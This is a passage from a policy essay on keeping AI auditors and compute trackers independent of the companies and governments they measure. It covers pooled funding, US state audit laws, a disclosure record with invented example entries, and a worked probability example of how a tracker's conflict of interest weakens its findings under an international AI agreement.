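The main weakness of AEF-1, as with Apollo Research's own rules, is that the measured party can still choose and pay its evaluator. But the standard is voluntary, and companies might refuse to work with evaluators who insisted on more. The terms SecureBio lists also leave a gap for trackers, because they assume that a developer is cooperating with the evaluator, and none deals specifically with a donor's shares or an estimate bought from an analyst.

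*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further, recommending that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit and that other team members disclose theirs. It also recommends that audit firms keep audits separate from consulting and avoid depending on any one client for a material part of their revenue. People moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, should wait out a cooling-off period. If that excludes too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor but not lead the audit.

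Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to having the audited company pay for its own audit. They listed insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy as possible payers, but said there was too little evidence to recommend one. This leaves the largest conflict of interest, payment by the audited company, unresolved.

The authors also have interests. They include staff of METR and Apollo Research, Epoch AI's director, and Girish Sastry, who has donated to Epoch AI. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). He then co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he writes that it wants to make outside audits "effective and universal". Many of these people would gain work or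 influence if audits became compulsory. But the paper lists their affiliations, and some of them would lose money or jobs under a ban on shares or a cooling-off period.

The auditor's rule on dependence can fit a tracker very badly. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields usually treat a client as material once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, and suggest that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier companies. Epoch AI's listed donations since 2022 include $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving and about $2.2 million from everyone else. If a 15% limit had applied to its donors, Coefficient Giving could have given only about $390,000, and Epoch AI's listed donations would have totaled about $2.6 million instead of $50 million.

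A cap makes much more sense for clients whose models or chips the tracker measures. But nobody outside Epoch AI could apply such a cap today, because Epoch AI doesn't publish what each client paid.

### Pooled funding

A pooled fund lets the companies being assessed pay for the work without letting any of them choose the assessor. Koivula and Tlaie proposed in 2025 that each leading AI company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

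Money would not be the obstacle. A contribution of 0.05% of the $600 billion in capital spending that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026 would raise $300 million, 60 times what Epoch AI spent in 2025. The actual amount would be smaller because some of this spending is not for general-purpose AI.

But companies could stop paying into the fund. Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start it, and a voluntary fund has to keep its contributors happy. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, has the same problem. Meta put an initial $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

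*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) proposes a compulsory payment plan modeled partly on the fees that fund the US body overseeing company auditors. One institution would decide which evaluators qualify. A separately governed administrator would collect the money in advance, then assign and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an assigned evaluator because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but couldn't choose a replacement. The fund would keep a protected reserve for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

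Their rule on pay is stricter than AEF-1's. Evaluators couldn't earn more for a favorable result or for finding more failures. The ban on paying more for failures matters for a treaty, because a tracker paid per violation would have a reason to over-report them. A bonus for accuracy, like the one in Gujarat, doesn't have this problem.

All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they are not neutral about new funding for evaluators. They also concede that most of the institutions their plan needs don't exist yet. The plan depends on legislation too, and a national law can't bind every country. Governments negotiating an AI agreement could instead write the payments into it, which is probably easier than getting each country to pass the same law later.

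MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports a simpler version of the idea, in which "auditees can pay but not select". Gujarat has used this rule since 2015. It would suit evaluators better than trackers, because nobody selects a tracker. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a closer model for trackers. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it jointly, while separate committees review its projects independently of the sponsors. A tracker whose funders have opposing interests can lose one by publishing an honest figure, but is less likely to lose them all at once.

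*The Benchmark Ceiling (2026)* argues that governments should fund benchmarks as they fund other scientific measurement, in institutes legally insulated from the organizations they measure. This would protect the institutes from companies, but CAISI's own government told it to stop publishing, which shows that an institute may also need protection from its government.

### Audit laws and the UN panel

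Illinois has gone furthest in law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that it was the third US state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require annual independent audits of them. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, requires the audits from January 2028. These are its terms on independence:

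- A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.
- The auditor's report must name the people involved, list their conflicts of interest and explain how the auditor manages conflicts.
- The lead auditor must sign the report.
- The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

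The developer still chooses the auditor and decides what to redact, even in the copy that goes to the state's attorney general. The act's definitions do not include "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free computing power would count. However, a developer that drops a strict auditor at least has to hire another.

The act also requires large private developers to list everyone who owns 5% or more. That rule would have missed Jaan Tallinn's estimated 1.15% stake in Anthropic even before the company went public. Thresholds meant to show who controls a company are too high for identifying conflicts of interest, because 1% of an AI company can be worth far more than a tracker will ever spend.

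California took a different approach. According to Kalkar and colleagues' summary of its laws, SB 813 lets a state agency designate organizations that demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods", and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register by 2029. SB 813 doesn't require any developer to get an evaluation, but the designations would still give customers, insurers and later lawmakers a list of vetted organizations.

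Neither state's law was written for trackers. Unlike an auditor, who works for a company under contract, a tracker usually has no contract with the company whose chips it counts.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, has rules for people instead of organizations. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose potential conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. Panel members with no conflicts can still cite a tracker that has them. But the limit on nationality addresses a problem that the American rules don't, and a verification body could copy it.

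### A disclosure record for each finding

Evaluators have disclosed little about the conditions of their work. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025. Only three explained how the evaluators were chosen, what conflicts of interest they had or what contracts governed the work, and even these mostly discussed the people hired to provide human comparison scores. Seven described the evaluators' access or resources. None specified when its findings would go out of date.

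Staufer and colleagues proposed a standard card to fill these gaps. A tracker would need a somewhat different card, because its conflicts often come from its donors and the data it buys. The seven items below follow from the cases, and no existing standard or law appears to require all of them. The example entries are invented and describe an estimate that a data center holds 120,000 chips.

| Item | Example entry |
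|---|---|
| Payer and amount | $400,000 from a foundation, a fifth of the tracker's spending this year. The foundation's founder owns shares in a rival of the site's operator. |
| Contract limits on publication | None. The foundation could not delay or change the figure. |
| Early access | One investment firm received the estimate nine days before the public. |
| In-kind support | Satellite images worth $30,000, free from the supplier. |
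| Staff holdings | One analyst owns chip shares and did not work on this estimate. |
| Data sources | Satellite images, a public electricity permit, and a paid analyst's figure for chips per building, which the tracker did not check. |
| Revisions | Raised from 100,000 on 3 March, after the permit became public. |

The record should also give the amount as a share of the recipient's spending. Epoch AI's $30,000 threshold for listing clients is reasonable for an organization of its size, but a payment of that size could fund a two-person tracker for months.

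The entry on data sources is the one existing disclosures most often lack, and it may be the most useful to a verification body. Inspectors can use it to see when two trackers have relied on the same analyst and to decide what to check first.

A tracker could fill in the record falsely. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that other fields deal with it through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. A verification body could ask to see a random sample of contracts. It could also keep sensitive entries confidential, since publishing each analyst's shareholdings would be intrusive and naming an informant could put them in danger.

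### Rules for the organization behind the finding

Recording a conflict of interest does not remove it, and the following rules would go further. They are inferences from the cases and from the proposals for evaluators, and nobody appears to have proposed them as a set for trackers.

The verification body should pay trackers from a pool funded by every party to the agreement. The parties should contribute several years in advance, so that a government can't punish an unwelcome finding by withholding next year's money. Outside the pool, each company or government that a tracker measures could be limited to providing perhaps 10% of the tracker's income. Donors who are not measured parties need a different rule because of how a cap would affect Epoch AI. Long grants that donors can't withdraw would reduce the pressure of renewals. The disclosure record should still list these donors' holdings.

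Recusal should cover anyone who owns shares in the measured party or its direct competitors, or recently worked for either. When the founder has the stake, as Dylan Patel does in companies SemiAnalysis rates, recusal does little, so a verification body should treat the whole organization as conflicted on that subject.

An accused government should have a right of reply with a fixed deadline, and the reply should appear beside the finding. Brundage and colleagues want a similar right for audited companies, which could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Under a treaty, a government given 30 days to reply could use that time to move its chips. A verification body could avoid this by asking for the reply after inspectors arrive but before anyone decides whether there was a breach.

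Once inspectors have counted the chips at some sites, the verification body can back-check a tracker by asking it to estimate the counts there. The body shouldn't tell the tracker the answers or which sites are part of the test, and it can pay a bonus for accuracy. This shows whether the tracker's estimates are consistently too high for one country, but it doesn't test how well the tracker finds hidden sites.

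Trackers should disclose enough of their methods for someone else to repeat the estimate. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide, asks evaluators to publish their methods, data sources and sources of error, but to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil later tests. Trackers have a similar reason to withhold details, since a full account of how they find data centers would help a government hide one. Commercial firms such as SemiAnalysis would also lose income if they published their models. In both cases, the tracker could deposit its method with the verification body, where experts from the accused country could examine it under a confidentiality agreement. If the tracker refuses, the verification body can still use the estimate as a tip.

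Finally, the people who review a tracker's work should come from more than one side. China is outside the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Brundage and colleagues found that all the founders of the AI Evaluator Forum were in the United States or Britain. Under an agreement between the United States and China, a review group might have two members from each and three from other countries. The group would deadlock if every member had a veto, so a majority should decide whether a method is sound, and dissenters should be able to publish their reasons.

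Chinese and US laws would both restrict reviewers' access to material. China requires companies to store important data locally and restricts its transfer abroad, and US export controls and investment reviews can block foreign access to US material. An agreement would need exceptions for the reviewers, or they would have to examine the material in the country that holds it.

### How much a conflict weakens a finding

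A conflict of interest affects how much a finding should change a verification body's opinion. Suppose that before any tracker reports, the body thinks 200 of 1,000 data centers break a limit on chips, so the chance for any one site is 20%. A tracker flags 90% of the sites that break the limit and wrongly flags 10% of those that comply.

The tracker flags 180 of the 200 violators and 80 of the 800 compliant sites. A flagged site therefore has a 180 in 260 chance of being a violator, or 69%. In general, if *p* is the chance before the report, *t* the share of violators the tracker flags and *f* the share of compliant sites it flags by mistake, the chance after the report is

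*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Now suppose the tracker's donor owns shares in a rival country's AI company, and this conflict of interest makes the tracker too ready to see violations, so *f* rises to 30%. The tracker still flags 180 violators but also flags 240 compliant sites, so the chance that a flagged site is a violator falls to 43%.

| Evidence against a site | Violators flagged | Compliant sites flagged | Chance of a violation |
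|---|---|---|---|
| One report, no conflict | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| One report, with the conflict | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| Two independent reports, no conflict | 162 | 8 | 95% |
| Two reports using the same data, no conflict | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| One report with the conflict, one independent report without | 162 | 24 | 87% |

A second tracker that is as accurate as the first and uses its own data raises the chance from 69% to 95%, because the two seldom make the same mistakes. A report that reuses the first tracker's data adds nothing, because it flags the same sites.

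The last row is the most encouraging for a verification body. A conflicted report confirmed by an independent one is stronger evidence than a single report without a conflict, so looking for a second source can be more useful than looking for one with no conflicts. The most important requirement is that the two sources use separate data, but a shared donor could still push both toward the same error.

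These figures assume that violations are common. If only 20 of the 1,000 sites broke the limit, the tracker without a conflict would flag 18 violators and 98 compliant sites, so a flagged site would have only a 16% chance of being a violator. A verification body that expects most parties to comply should therefore be slow to accuse a party based on one report, however independent the source.

Some conflicts have the opposite effect and make a tracker miss violations, as might happen if the site's owner were a client. These errors produce no false accusation for anyone to notice. In the first example, a site that the tracker did not flag has about a 3% chance of being a violator. If the conflict cut the share of violators the tracker flags from 90% to 50%, that chance would rise to 12%.

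A verification body would not know a tracker's true error rate, but it could use back-checks to estimate it. Suppose it tests a tracker on 20 sites that inspectors know to be compliant. A tracker that wrongly flags 10% of such sites would make two mistakes on average, and one that wrongly flags 30% would make six. If the body suspended any tracker with five or more mistakes, it would suspend the worse one about 76% of the time and the better one about 4% of the time. Twenty sites are enough to detect a large bias but not a small one.

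### Three uses of a tracker's finding

How strict the rules need to be depends on how the verification body uses the finding. These rules are also inferences, though the IAEA already separates raising questions from drawing conclusions in much the same way.

| Use | Harm if the finding is wrong | What the source needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a question | A government has to answer a letter | A named source, at least in confidence, and a list of its data sources |
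| Supporting an inspection request | Inspectors enter a site without good reason and may see commercial or military secrets | The full disclosure record, recusal, recent back-checks and, if possible, a second source with its own data |
| Proving a breach | Sanctions, or the collapse of the agreement | All of the above, plus funding without control by measured parties, methods open to the accused, a right of reply and review by people from several countries |

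A 43% chance of a violation is enough to justify a question. Even SemiAnalysis, which has customers among the chip makers, could supply a question, and so could an anonymous employee if the body can check part of the account. A government might object that the questions damage its reputation, particularly if trackers watch it more closely than its rivals. The body can limit the damage by keeping questions private until the government has had time to answer, and by publishing each year how many questions it asked about each party.

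An inspection request needs a higher probability, because a site visit is intrusive. A 69% chance might be enough for a quick visit, and 87% for a longer one. The agreement would have to set these levels, and governments with many data centers would presumably want them high.

No tracker's finding should be treated as proof of a breach by itself. Even two independent reports that give a 95% chance of a breach would be wrong about one accused site in 20, and that figure comes from an example with known error rates. At this stage, the body should use trackers' findings to support what its own inspectors found. Kalkar and colleagues make a similar distinction for evaluators, whose findings they describe as "evidence, not verdicts", for regulators and courts to judge.

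The difficult case is a government that refuses an inspection. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company denies access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. A verification body could do the same with a government, but the trackers' findings would then carry much more weight than anyone intended. Trackers whose estimates might be used this way need to meet the strictest rules before a dispute starts, because nobody would trust reforms made during it.

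### Costs for small trackers

Staufer and colleagues warn that fuller reporting could burden small evaluators, and these rules could burden small trackers in the same way. If a tracker covered 200 data centers and each record took two hours, one person would need ten weeks to complete them. Keeping one standing record for the whole organization, with separate entries only for findings that differ from it, could cut this to a few days. A tracker that only supplies tips would need even less time.

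The rules on funding could cost more. If a verification body wanted Epoch AI to give up its AI company clients, it should offer to replace the income, which was probably less than $3.5 million over 2024 and 2025. That would be a small expense for a pool the size Koivula and Tlaie had in mind. The pool should also pay for back-checks and legal help, since a tracker with five employees can't easily defend itself against a government or a chip maker that threatens to sue.

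Strict rules without this support would favor the largest trackers and drive out the rest. The verification body might then have one carefully governed source instead of two. In the example above, losing the second independent report lowers the estimated probability of a violation from 95% to 69%. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of their fund for new entrants and shared methods. A verification body should do the same for trackers and give some of that money to organizations outside the United States and Britain.
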